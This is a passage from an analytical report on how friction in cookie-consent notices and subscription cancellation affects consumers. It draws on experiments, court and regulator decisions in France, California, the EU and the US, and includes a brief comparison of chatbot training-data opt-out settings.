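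Surveys also have weaknesses. People give up nothing by saying they dislike tracking in general, and they can still reasonably accept it on a particular site. For example, 55% of the French participants said they were comfortable accepting all cookies on shopping sites. Results also depend on how researchers group the answers. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own choices and counted 25 whose behaviour did not match their ideal settings. But 11 of those 25 had "somewhat" agreed that their behaviour matched, three were neutral, and only 11 disagreed to any degree.

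Bielova and colleagues argue that their notices with warnings or a highlighted refusal option brought choices closer to people's preferences. Between 34% and 47% of people refused or chose individual settings, and 31% to 48% had said that they would want to. These similar totals do not prove that the people who refused or chose settings were the same people who had said they would want to. A strongly worded label can also push people towards refusal, just as hiding the refusal button pushes them towards acceptance.

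Whether people will make an extra click is a better test of how much they care. Farronato and colleagues also tried the reverse design, with the accept option on the second screen, and acceptance on the assigned sites fell from 65% to about 19%. Most people who accept tracking evidently don't value it enough to open a menu for it. Judging by how many refusals disappeared when refusing took the same extra step, most people who refuse don't care enough to open a menu either. For these people, an unwanted answer on one website is probably a small loss.

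The loss is much larger for a minority. Farronato and colleagues fitted a model in which each option *k* on the notice has a value *u*ₖ to the person, and the chance of choosing it is:

P(*k*) = exp(*u*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

The sum runs over accepting, refusing, customising and closing the notice. Refusing has a value of 0 when its button is on the first screen. Moving the button behind the settings menu subtracts an amount *C* from that value, which divides the odds of refusing rather than accepting by exp(*C*). The model sorts people into three types: acceptors (45%), who like sharing data; rejectors (18%), who strongly dislike it; and discerners (37%), who are more moderate and more willing to customise. For rejectors, *C* is 2.65, so hiding the button divides their odds of refusing rather than accepting by about 14.

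Rejectors still rarely click "Accept". In the model, those who believe closing a notice refuses cookies usually close it, and most American websites track them anyway. Counting clicks on "Accept" would miss this harm.

The researchers converted the model's values into dollars by using participants' household incomes to price the time an extra click takes. Moving the refusal back to the first screen, while closing the notice still counted as acceptance, would be worth about $0.62 a week to the average user, $2.51 to a rejector and between $0.20 and $0.23 to the others. Rejectors make up 18% of users but would receive about 70% of the total benefit.

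These dollar figures are less secure than the experimental results. They depend on the assumption that people's choices, once corrected for mistaken beliefs about what closing the notice means, show what is good for them. The paper's description of the model also swaps the share of people who think closing means refusing with the share who think it means accepting. The estimates would change only if this error entered the calculation.

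In a January 2026 version of the paper, Lin (2026) also surveys the original participants, a second American sample and a European sample. The three groups held similar attitudes to privacy and consent notices, which makes it more plausible that the estimates of what people want apply in Europe. However, the European survey did not repeat the randomised test of the notices.

Better notices still take time to answer. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral notice in normal browsing. Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single browser choice applied to every site would be worth $3.70 a week more than the best notice, even if people correctly understood what closing that notice does. Most of that gain comes from time saved.

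*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes that, at least where the stakes are high, consent should count only if people show that they understand what they are agreeing to, for instance by passing a short test like those in online ethics training. It reports preliminary experiments suggesting that this is feasible. Such a test would deliberately make accepting harder than refusing. The reverse design in the American experiment suggests that acceptance would fall steeply as a result, even among people who don't object to tracking.

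## How to estimate the effect on cancellation

Clicking "Accept" on a cookie notice is at least a choice, but a subscriber who pays for another month may not have made one. Some subscribers stay because they value the service, some have forgotten it, and some want to leave but find the process too hard, and their payments look the same in the company's accounts.

Estimates of wasted spending can combine the effects of several causes. The UK government's impact assessment of subscription traps estimated that consumers spend £26 billion a year on subscriptions, including about £1.6 billion on ones they consider poor value, with a plausible range of £0.53 billion to £3.89 billion. The government blamed both difficult cancellation and poor information before and after sign-up, so the figure does not measure how much people would save from easier cancellation alone.

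To separate the causes, a researcher can change one thing at a time:

| Reason for staying | What to change | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| The customer values the service | End the subscription by default, with a one-click way to rejoin | The customer rejoins |
| The customer has forgotten it | Send a reminder, but keep the same cancellation process | The customer starts to cancel |
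| Leaving is too hard | Shorten the process, but keep the same reminders | A customer who starts to cancel finishes |

Usage records also help, although they can mislead. Someone who has not opened a video service for six months probably gets little from it, but people may value a backup service they never need.

As with consent notices, the cleanest way to test the effect of friction is to randomly assign people to a short or a long cancellation process, with the same prices and reminders for everyone.

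The researcher should assign customers to a cancellation process before they look for a way to cancel, and count all of them, because a study that starts with people who have clicked "Cancel" misses those who never found the button. The researcher should also count the people who clicked as a separate group. They remembered the subscription, so forgetting cannot explain why some of them fail to finish. The study should also record whether they go on to use the service, which mattered in the Amazon Prime case.

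Two large studies of why subscribers stay used other methods. One followed people whose payment cards changed, and the other varied what happened at the end of a trial subscription.

### When the payment card changes

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment card replacements to study cancellation. When a card expires or its owner loses it, the replacement has new details, and the customer usually has to give them to the subscription company before it can charge again. A subscription that had been renewing automatically then ends unless the customer acts.

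The researchers used records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021. They chose ten monthly services, which they could not name, in fields such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, all on cards that changed once, about 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% in each of the two months around a card change. The true jump was probably sharper, since the researchers could not date each change exactly and the losses spread over two months.

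Some people might have moved the subscription to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level on the new card, which suggests that most people kept using it as before. A lapse is still an imperfect sign that someone wanted to leave, because about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, whenever they stopped, later came back.

Einav and colleagues fitted two models to put a monetary value on the drop. In the inattention model, subscribers think about the subscription only in some months, and leave if it is no longer worth the price. The monthly chance of thinking about it averaged 18% and ranged from under 5% to 50% across the ten services. In the switching-cost model, subscribers think about it every month but leave only if they are unhappy enough to make the effort worthwhile.

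Inertia raised revenue by an average of 87% in the inattention model and 120% in the switching-cost model, compared with a simulation without inertia. The share of total revenue that comes from inertia is smaller. If a company earns $187 instead of the $100 it would have earned without inertia, $87 of the $187, or 47%, comes from inertia. The equivalent share in the switching-cost model is 55%. The increase also varied widely between services. In the inattention model, it was 14% for one service and 230% for another.

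These figures combine the effects of cancellation friction, inattention and other inertia, because a card change both reminds customers that they are paying and lets them leave without going through the company's cancellation process. The two models fit the data about equally well for half the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the rest. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial.

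The 120% figure compares a default of renewal with a default of lapse. In the simulation without inertia, the effort of switching falls on customers who want to renew, and some of them let a subscription lapse that they would otherwise have kept. A company that only simplified its cancellation page should therefore expect to lose less.

In *Discussion*, a talk at the FTC about the study, Strulov-Shlain argued that the remedy depends on why people fail to cancel. A shorter process does little for someone who has forgotten the subscription. Einav and colleagues simulated a rule that ends a subscription every six months unless the customer renews it, which would help both people who forget and people put off by the effort of cancelling. The rule removed 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the switching-cost model.

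The ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was 75% larger on average for the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and economists treat them as a sign of low financial sophistication.

All of these estimates take the original subscribers and the prices as given. If people expect to forget to cancel, some will never sign up, and a study of existing subscribers cannot count them.

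### When people see the renewal coming

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tried to count those people in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*. Between May and August 2018, about 1.4 million readers reached the paywall of a large European newspaper, which asked to remain anonymous, and saw a randomly chosen trial offer. Some trials renewed automatically into a paid subscription, while others ended unless the reader chose to continue. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99).

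After the trial, everyone faced the same prices (€19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99) and could cancel in the same ways, by phone, letter, email, or contact page. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020 and counted every type of subscription the newspaper sold, so a reader who declined the trial but bought a different subscription still appeared in the results.

| Outcome | Automatic renewal compared with automatic ending |
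|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Time subscribed in the first months after the trial | 20% to 38% more |
| Readers who subscribed at any time in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any time, including the trial | 23% fewer |

The automatic-renewal offer initially increased the time readers were subscribed, but the gain shrank each month and the newspaper lost readers in the long run. After about a year, readers who had seen the offer were subscribed for less time than the others. These large percentages apply to a small number of subscribers, since fewer than one reader in 200 subscribed.

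Usage records suggest that many people who stayed subscribed had not wanted to. Among people who took the two-week €0.99 trial and were still subscribed in the following two weeks, 91% of those who had chosen to continue visited the website, compared with 49% of those whose trial had renewed automatically. The gap is wide, though the groups were small (75 and 85 people) and two weeks is a short time.

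Miller and colleagues then used a model to estimate how many readers foresaw their own inertia. About 46% of readers were inert, meaning here that they had an 85% chance of not cancelling in any month when they wanted to. About 92% of these inert readers were estimated to be aware of their inertia, though the estimate was as low as 83% in versions of the model using other samples. Aware readers took the automatic-renewal trial only if it seemed worth the risk of paying for longer than they wanted.

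This seems to contradict the rebate experiment by Tasoff and Letzler, in which people greatly overestimated their chance of sending in a form. Differences in who accepts such an offer may partly explain this. Many readers who foresaw their inertia declined the automatic-renewal trial, so readers who did not foresee it were up to five times as common among those who took the trial as in the population. Overconfidence can therefore be common among people who end up paying even if it is rare among everyone who sees the offer.

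The avoidance is well established because readers were randomly assigned to offers. The share who foresaw their inertia is much less certain, because nobody asked readers what they expected and the main model allows only complete awareness or none. One alternative version of the model attributes inertia to varying cancellation costs and lets people partly underestimate them. The estimated share who do so is 77%, with a confidence interval from 13% to 80%.

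The experiment also varied the default but not the cancellation process, so it cannot show what effect an easier exit would have had. In the main model, the effort of cancelling is equivalent to only about €0.22, compared with a monthly price of €34.99. But the model also includes an 85% chance of inaction, which covers forgetting, reluctance and procrastination. A reader who keeps putting off a phone call would count as inactive, even though they might have cancelled with an online button.

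### What a delay costs

A simple illustration shows how a monthly chance of leaving turns into money. Suppose someone wants to leave and succeeds each month with probability *p*, starting before the next payment. The chance of making at least one unwanted payment is 1 − *p*, the chance of making at least two is (1 − *p*)², and so on. The expected number of unwanted paid months is the sum:

(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³ + … = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

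For a subscription that costs $10 a month:

| Monthly chance of leaving, *p* | Expected unwanted months | Expected cost | Where *p* comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $10 | Invented |
| 0.2 | 4 | $40 | Invented |
| 0.18 | 4.6 | $46 | Average attention in Einav and colleagues' model |
| 0.15 | 5.7 | $57 | Inert readers in Miller and colleagues' model |

The formula assumes that *p* and the price stay the same, that each month is independent of the last, and that the person never changes their mind, gets a refund or reaches the end of the contract. If one payment is due before the first chance to leave, the person pays for an extra month, and the first two costs become $20 and $50.

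An average *p* can also hide most of the harm. Suppose half of the customers who want to leave a company have a 90% chance of leaving each month and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is 50%, which would suggest one unwanted month per customer. The true average is about 4.6 months, and the slower half pays for nearly all of the unwanted months.

To see which remedy would help, we can split *p* into the chance *r* that someone remembers and tries to cancel in a given month, and the chance *s* that an attempt succeeds:

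*p* = *r* × *s*

If the chance of trying to cancel is *r* = 0.25 and the chance of succeeding is *s* = 0.8, then *p* = 0.2 and the cost is $40. A perfect cancellation process raises *s* to 1 and cuts the cost to $30. A reminder that instead doubles *r* and leaves *s* at 0.8 cuts the cost to $15. If the values are swapped, so that people usually try but seldom succeed, the perfect process cuts the cost from $40 to $2.50. A regulator who knows only *p* cannot tell these situations apart. In practice the two chances also affect each other, since people who expect a long phone call may not try.

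### After a law makes leaving easier

A law that changes the cancellation process for many customers on a known date could provide the test that neither large study ran. Germany is an obvious candidate because, since July 2022, companies that offer subscriptions to German consumers online have had to provide a cancellation button.

So far, the published checks count websites with a proper cancellation button, not customers who cancelled. According to Sheil and colleagues, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) looked at about 840 websites in 2022 and found no button on 349 of them. The federation checked another 2,946 websites for *Ein Jahr Kündigungsbutton* (2023), a year after the law requiring the button took effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) cited a consumer organisation's figure that 20% of websites still didn't comply with the law.

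Non-compliance would make any estimate understate the button's effect. If the cancellation rate rises by 4 percentage points across all websites but only 80% of them add a working button, the effect on the sites with the button is about 5 points. This assumes that no site had a button before and that the law didn't affect cancellations on the other sites.

The United States offers more comparisons, because states act at different times. According to Skadden's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), about 30 states now have some law on automatic renewal or easy cancellation. A researcher could compare the change in a state with a new law to the change over the same months in a state without one:

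Effect = (after − before, with the new law) − (after − before, without it)

The subtraction removes changes that affect both states, such as a recession or a national price rise. But a company may simplify cancellation nationwide when one state requires it, and the comparison would then understate the law's effect. Many laws also cover disclosure and consent, so some of the measured effect may come from those rules rather than from easier cancellation.

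The choice of outcome matters as much as the comparison. When cancelling becomes easier, people who have wanted to cancel for months may all do so at once, so cancellations could jump and then fall back even though the benefit lasts. The share of unused accounts still being billed would be a steadier measure.

Share prices give an indirect estimate. *Subscription Revenue Models as Financing Models* (Hagerty, 2025) studies how investors reacted to the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule of 2023–2024 and to its 2024 lawsuit against the software company Adobe. Subscription companies lost about 2% of their value, and those that investors associated with difficult cancellation tended to lose more.

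That is much smaller than an 87% increase in revenue, but the two numbers measure different things. Investors were judging a rule about cancellation, which would do little for forgetful customers, and they had reason to doubt that it would survive. A court struck the rule down in July 2025, before its effect could be compared with their estimate.

### The case for retention steps

Companies say that some cancellation steps are useful. NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, made this argument when it opposed New York City's cancellation rule. It described managing a subscription as a chance for the customer to consider a lower price or a different service, and warned that rigid requirements would raise costs.

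A discount can help someone who likes a service but finds it too expensive. *A large U.S. publisher improves subscriber retention*, a vendor's account of its own work by Mather Economics, describes a publisher that let some digital subscribers cancel online. The publisher asked whether they were sure, offered a temporary discount and then showed a short survey to those who still wanted to cancel. Mather Economics reports that this process "saved" 42% of attempted cancellations. The cancellation rate rose by only 2.32%, while the rate at which former subscribers came back rose by 45% within six months.

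The returning subscribers are a good argument for easy cancellation. The 42% is weaker evidence for the discount, because it combines people who accepted the discount with people who gave up or decided to stay at the first question. The publisher also introduced online cancellation and the discount together, so the small rise in cancellations does not isolate the effect of easier cancellation.

The argument that easier cancellation would raise prices is harder to dismiss. Suppose 100 customers each pay $10 a month, and 20 of them would rather leave. If all 20 go, the company has to charge the other 80 $12.50 to earn the same $1,000. Competition might prevent that, and the company's costs might fall too, but some increase is plausible. Neither large study measured how prices respond, and Einav and colleagues say this could offset part of their estimated effect. But in this example, the company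 can charge $10 only because 20 people pay for something they do not want.

Making cancellation easier can also attract customers. Marshall, in *Consumers say they would buy more subscriptions if canceling was easier*, reports that 67% of American consumers in one survey said they would be more likely to subscribe to digital publications if canceling were easier. But people may not do what they say in a survey. Miller and colleagues have better evidence from actual choices, although it concerns renewal rather than cancellation. Automatic renewal deterred about as many readers as adding €4 to the trial price would have.

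The newspaper still earned slightly more from automatic renewal. By month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated gain was still about 2.5 cents for each reader who saw the offer, compared with average revenue of about 29 cents. A company that gave up automatic renewal might therefore lose some money even as it gained readers.

A company can test whether customers stay because of a retention offer or because of the extra screens that come with it. It would offer every departing customer the same discount, showing a random half the offer on the same page as the final cancellation button and the other half the offer followed by several more screens. If the longer version keeps more people but no more of them accept the discount, the extra screens explain the difference.

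## What the law requires of consent choices

Regulators do not need an experiment to find a consent screen unlawful. In the main European and Californian cases they compared the path to "yes" with the path to "no", much as an auditor would, without estimating how many people the difference had swayed. A reader can put three questions to any screen that asks for data:

1. Is refusing as easy as accepting?
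2. Is withdrawing consent later as easy as giving it was?
3. Can the company prove that people agreed?

The European Union and California start from opposite defaults. In the European Union, a website needs consent before it sets most cookies, so a visitor who does nothing has not agreed. In California, a business can generally sell or share an adult's data until they opt out. A consent screen in California can therefore pass a test that counts steps while the business still profits from people who do nothing.

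### Refusal and withdrawal in Europe

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires consent for most cookies, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines what counts as consent. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information and by a clear action.

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and adds: "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." This rule applies to people who have already consented. The rule on a first refusal comes from the separate requirement that consent be freely given, so a notice can satisfy one rule and break the other. For example, a site might show "Accept all" and "Reject all" side by side on the first visit, but require someone who accepts and later changes their mind to open the privacy policy, click a link to the settings, switch off advertising and save. The site satisfies the rule on refusal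 but breaks Article 7(3), because consenting takes one click and withdrawing takes four.

Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, suggest that a notice on the page may be the easiest way for people to withdraw consent, even if they gave it through their browser settings. A permanent link that reopens the original notice would be nearly as easy.

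The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines on deceptive design in social media in 2023. The Board uses the term "longer than necessary" for friction asymmetry, where a privacy control takes more steps than the option that gives away more data. It also lists patterns that counting steps would not detect, such as emotional appeals, faint text and ambiguous wording. The guidelines show how the regulators read the GDPR, but they are not law themselves.

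### Google and Facebook in France

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, applied the requirement of free consent in a way that auditors can check by counting clicks. In January 2022, it announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over the cookie notices on google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com. Silicon UK's *Google Faces French 150m Euro Fine For Cookie Breach* quotes the CNIL's finding that "several clicks are required to refuse all cookies, against a single one". Fox Rothschild's *CNIL Hits Google With €150 Million Fine Over Cookie Consent Violations* (2022) lists three actions in a typical refusal of this kind: open "manage options", change the settings and confirm.

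The CNIL reasoned that people expect to reach a website quickly, so a slower refusal pushes them towards consent, according to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook*. The CNIL also cited research in which 93% of internet users never went past the first window of a cookie notice, as JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022) reports. The options in that window therefore matter for most users, though the figure doesn't measure how many of the 93% would have refused there. Google and Facebook had three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, after which they would owe €100,000 per day of delay.

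The CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) records that in April 2021 the authority had accepted that google.fr now told visitors clearly what its cookies were for and how to refuse them. Eight months later it fined Google anyway, because refusing cookies took longer than accepting them.

Facebook's notice also had a labelling problem that fewer clicks would not have fixed. To refuse cookies, users first had to click a button labelled "accept cookies", which Computer Weekly reports the CNIL found confusing.

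### Who has to prove it

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that a person consented. A log of clicks on "Accept" is not enough alone, because whether a click counts as valid consent depends on what the user was shown. *EU cookie compliance faces pressure as regulators tighten scrutiny and reform stalls*, published by the civil-society project CADE, advises companies to keep records of how the notice worked and which version each user saw. These records matter most when a company tests several designs at once. If half its users saw a notice without a refusal button and it cannot tell which half, it will struggle to show that any particular user's consent was valid.

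Complaints have also become harder to dismiss. The privacy group noyb represented a person who complained about the cookie notice of the Flemish broadcaster VRT, and the Belgian regulator proposed dismissing the complaint because noyb had used a standardised process. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board published a binding decision that this was not abuse and told the regulator to examine the notice. As CADE points out, the decision sets no new standard for consent. But it helps anyone who audits many sites with the same method and wants to complain about the results.

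### The unfinished EU reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, that websites must let users refuse consent with a single click or something equivalent. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for the same purpose for six months. Websites would also have to obey machine-readable choices sent by a browser.

EU governments agreed their own version on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it keeps the one-click refusal, cuts the wait to four months and drops the browser duty. The governments' version also lists six purposes that would need no consent, including a site's own anonymous visitor counts and measuring ads matched only to the page on screen. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany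 thought three months was long enough and voted against the text, as did Austria and Estonia.

None of this is law yet, so the existing rules still apply. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments in the Parliament. The governments' version would then give member states 24 months to change their national laws, so that deadline could hardly fall before 2029.

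The argument over months is really about friction over time. A site that remembers a "yes" for a year but repeats its question after every "no" makes refusing a recurring task. If someone has a chance *q* of refusing each time, the chance of refusing *n* times in a row is *q*ⁿ. Take *q* = 0.9:

| Rule on asking again | Requests in a year | Chance of refusing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month wait | 2 | 81% |
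| Four-month wait | 3 | 73% |
| No wait, 30 visits | 30 | 4% |

The 90% figure is hypothetical, and real answers are not independent because people form habits. Still, having a minimum wait matters far more than whether it is four months or six.

### California's symmetry rule

California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice". Under section 7004(a)(2), as paraphrased in Mondaq's *California's Top Privacy Cop Issues First Enforcement Decision*, the path to a more protective option may not be longer or more difficult than the path to a less protective one. The regulation counts the steps to opt out from the click on the link that lets people stop the sale or sharing of their data, and the steps to opt back in from the person's first sign of wanting to do so. Fixing these starting points avoids the kind of dispute that arose over Amazon Prime, where the ratio of steps depended on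 the starting page.

The California Privacy Protection Agency applied the rule to the carmaker American Honda in March 2025. Goodwin's *California Privacy Agency Signals Stronger CCPA Enforcement in Settlement With Honda* (2025) describes the two paths through Honda's cookie tool:

| Direction | Actions | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of sale and sharing | Switch off a setting, then click "Confirm My Choices" | 2 |
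| Opt back in | Click "Accept All" | 1 |

Honda's ratio of clicks to refuse to clicks to accept is 2, but the difference is only one click. According to Goodwin, the agency thought Honda should have offered a "Reject All" button as well. McDermott Will & Emery's *CPPA Puts the Brakes on Honda's Data Privacy Practices* interprets the rule as requiring the same number of steps each way. That strict interpretation may prohibit some differences that change few decisions, because visitors in the German shop experiment who could see every box made several extra clicks to refuse. But it lets a company check its own compliance in a minute, and it stops the company from arguing that its customers would have accepted anyway.

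Honda also demanded too much information. Its web form asked for eight pieces of personal data (nine by McDermott Will & Emery's count) for every kind of privacy request, although Honda generally needed only two to find a customer in its records, according to Inside Privacy's *Honda Settles CPPA Allegations Regarding California Consumer Privacy Act Violations*. Some of those requests, such as opting out of the sale of data, do not require a company to verify identity. That makes sense, because a stranger who opted someone else out would do hardly any harm.

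Honda agreed to pay $632,500 and change its process, the CPPA (2025) announced. Honda did not admit liability, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* attributes $382,500 of the total to 153 consumers at $2,500 each, the maximum for an unintentional violation. The remaining $250,000 covers everything else, so the total doesn't show how much Honda paid for requiring one extra click.

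Later Californian cases concerned opt-outs that did not work. In May 2025 the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because a faulty cookie notice kept customers from opting out for 40 days. In September it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, in part because its opt-out form did not stop trackers from sharing data. An auditor who only counted clicks on that form could have passed it. An audit therefore also has to check what happens to the data after someone opts out, which a record of the site's network traffic can show.

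### Whether equal clicks are enough

Google's third French cookie fine shows that a company can make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them and still lack valid consent. Until October 2023, people creating a Google account found it harder to refuse cookies for personalised advertising than to accept them. Google then added a button that made the two equally easy. In September 2025 the CNIL still fined the company €325 million, for the cookies and for advertisements placed among Gmail messages. According to the CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), even with the new button, users who refused personalised advertising got cookies for generic advertising instead, and Google did not tell them that using its services depended on accepting one or the other. The cookie breach affected more than 74 million accounts.

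The authority did not forbid that arrangement. The CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) says a company may make access depend on cookies if it presents the alternatives in a balanced way and people understand the consequences. An auditor therefore has to check what people turn down when they refuse, as well as how many clicks refusing takes.

Wording is harder to regulate than the number of steps because neutral wording is hard to define. A notice that offers "Accept" beside "Continue with a limited experience" favours the first button. "Accept to be tracked" beside "Continue without being tracked" describes both outcomes, but people in the French experiment refused far more often when they saw these labels than when they saw the standard ones. A company could call these labels biased, and a privacy group could say the same of plain "Accept", which does not mention tracking. No experiment settles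 which notice is fair, because that depends on what people need to know before they answer.

An auditor can find some faults without a theory of what counts as neutral, though. Facebook's "accept cookies" button misdescribed what it did, and the label check for cancellation pages would catch that. An auditor can also check whether the notice mentions what users lose by choosing one option but omits what they lose by choosing the other.

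It is sensible to treat an equal number of steps for accepting and refusing as a minimum. An unexplained extra step for refusal is easy to find and is strong evidence against a company, but equal steps are much weaker evidence in its favour.

### Chatbot conversations as training data

Chatbot providers face the same design choice when they want to train models on users' conversations. The three services below are examples from 2025. Providers change these screens often, so anyone judging one now should count again, using both a new account and an old one.

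- **Claude.** In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not previously trained on consumer chats by default, asked existing users to decide. Its notice had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and a smaller switch for training, already set to on. Agreeing to everything took one click. Accepting the terms without the training took two, the same count as in Honda's cookie tool.
- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI trained on conversations from personal accounts by default. Users could stop this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls of the settings menu.
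- **Gemini.** Google tied training to a setting that saved users' activity, which was on by default for adults. Turning it off also cost people their saved chat history, a price that no click count records.

If an account starts with training turned on, the fair comparison is between the zero steps the user took to opt in and the number it takes to find the switch that turns it off. This difference exists even if the switch itself takes as many clicks to turn off as to turn on. California's rule compares opting out with opting back in, so it would not capture this difference. It is also unclear whether the rule applies, since a company that trains its own model may not be selling or sharing the data.

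In Europe, a switch that starts in the "on" position cannot produce consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about the lottery website Planet49, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A provider that trains on users' data by default therefore has to rely on another legal ground, usually its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against those of its users. Users then have a right to object. Article 7(3) of the GDPR, which requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, doesn't apply because they never consented. The GDPR does tell companies to facilitate objections, but it sets no similar benchmark for how easy objecting must be.

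In May 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this approach when it refused a consumer group's request for an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court did so partly because users could object or make their posts private. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and concerned public posts, so it carries less weight for private chatbot conversations. The text that EU governments agreed in October 2026 would go further and write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a ground for developing and operating AI. According to Cornelißen, it would also guarantee the right to object to any such use of personal data, whatever the legal ground.

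Objecting late protects users less with AI training than with cookies. A user who refuses tracking after a month can delete the cookies and stop most of the collection. Turning off a training setting after a month can keep future conversations out of training, but the provider cannot easily remove what a finished model has already learned from the old ones. For training, the default setting therefore matters more than the number of clicks it takes to change it.

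## What the law requires of cancellation

A customer who wants to stop paying can rarely point to a test as exact as California's count of steps for data choices. Laws on cancellation use four main kinds of duty, and many combine them:

| Duty | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be "simple" | US federal law | Obstacles that no legislator foresaw, including confusing wording | Borderline cases, because nobody knows in advance how many steps are too many |
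| Leaving must be as easy as joining | The FTC's 2024 rule, now struck down | Extra screens, and phone calls to end online subscriptions | Slow exits from services that are also slow to join |
| The website must have a cancellation button | Germany | Missing or hidden exits | Notice periods, exit fees and customers who have forgotten the subscription |
| The company may not use certain obstacles | California's limits on retention offers | The obstacles on the list | Any obstacle invented later |

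Suppose a streaming service lets people join with two clicks but makes them cancel through a chatbot that asks four questions and takes three minutes. Under the first duty, the company can argue that a three-minute process is simple, and a court would have to decide. The service clearly breaks the second duty. It breaks the third unless it also has a working button. It breaks the fourth only if the list mentions chatbots.

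If a gym signs people up in person, with a 40-minute tour and a paper contract, a law requiring cancellation to be as easy as sign-up might let it make cancelling take 40 minutes too. A law requiring cancellation to be simple would prohibit that.

### The federal law in the United States

The main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which applies to online sales with a negative option. As Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) explains, the seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing information, obtain the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

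Congress did not define "simple" in ROSCA. The Amazon Prime case ended without a verdict on what the word means, and the settlement binds only Amazon, so a company with a five-click cancellation process still can't be sure it complies. ROSCA also doesn't cover subscriptions that people sign up for in person or by phone, so the FTC has to rely on its general power against unfair and deceptive practices in those cases.

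The FTC has enforced the law despite its vagueness. Gibson Dunn lists a $7.5 million settlement over allegedly hidden cancellation options and a $60 million one over renewal disclosures and refunds. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) reports that the FTC and the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer on 2 October 2026. The complaint is mostly about hidden fees, but it also alleges that the retailer did not adequately disclose how to cancel automatic refills.

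### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC tried to replace "simple" with a standard that was easier to check. Its rule of October 2024 required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, and to let people who had joined online cancel online. The rule also covered sales made by phone and in person. A gym that enrolled people at the front desk would have had to let them cancel online or by phone.

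The rule also barred sellers from making customers talk to a live or virtual representative, such as a chatbot, to cancel if they had joined online without talking to one. This would have applied to the streaming service above, however polite and quick its chatbot was. But a company that sold subscriptions through a chatbot could have required a chatbot conversation to cancel them, as long as cancelling was no harder than joining. As more companies sell through AI assistants, that exception would have covered more customers.

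A 2023 draft of the rule would have required sellers to ask cancelling customers whether they wanted to hear other offers before presenting any. The FTC dropped this requirement from the final text. Gibson Dunn still lists limits on some retention attempts among the rule's requirements, perhaps because a long series of offers would have made cancelling harder than signing up.

The rule never took full effect. In July 2025, days before sellers had to comply with its main provisions, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule. According to Gibson Dunn, which represented the industry groups that sued, the court did so because the FTC had not published a required analysis in time. When a proposed FTC rule would affect the national economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives for public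 comment. The FTC had first estimated a smaller effect and skipped this analysis. It published one with the final rule, but the court held that this was too late.

The $100 million threshold was easy to reach. The FTC had estimated that about 106,000 businesses offered negative options, so an average cost of $943 each would have been enough. The judge who presided over the agency's hearing concluded that the total would exceed the threshold unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of the cheapest professional help.

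The court did not decide whether the FTC may require easy cancellation, so the agency could write much the same rule again if it followed the proper procedure. It took the first step on 11 March 2026, when it issued a notice and asked for comments on whether to amend its existing rule, which dates from 1973 and covers only prenotification plans such as book clubs. It also asked about parts of the 2024 rule and possible exemptions. Comments closed on 13 April.

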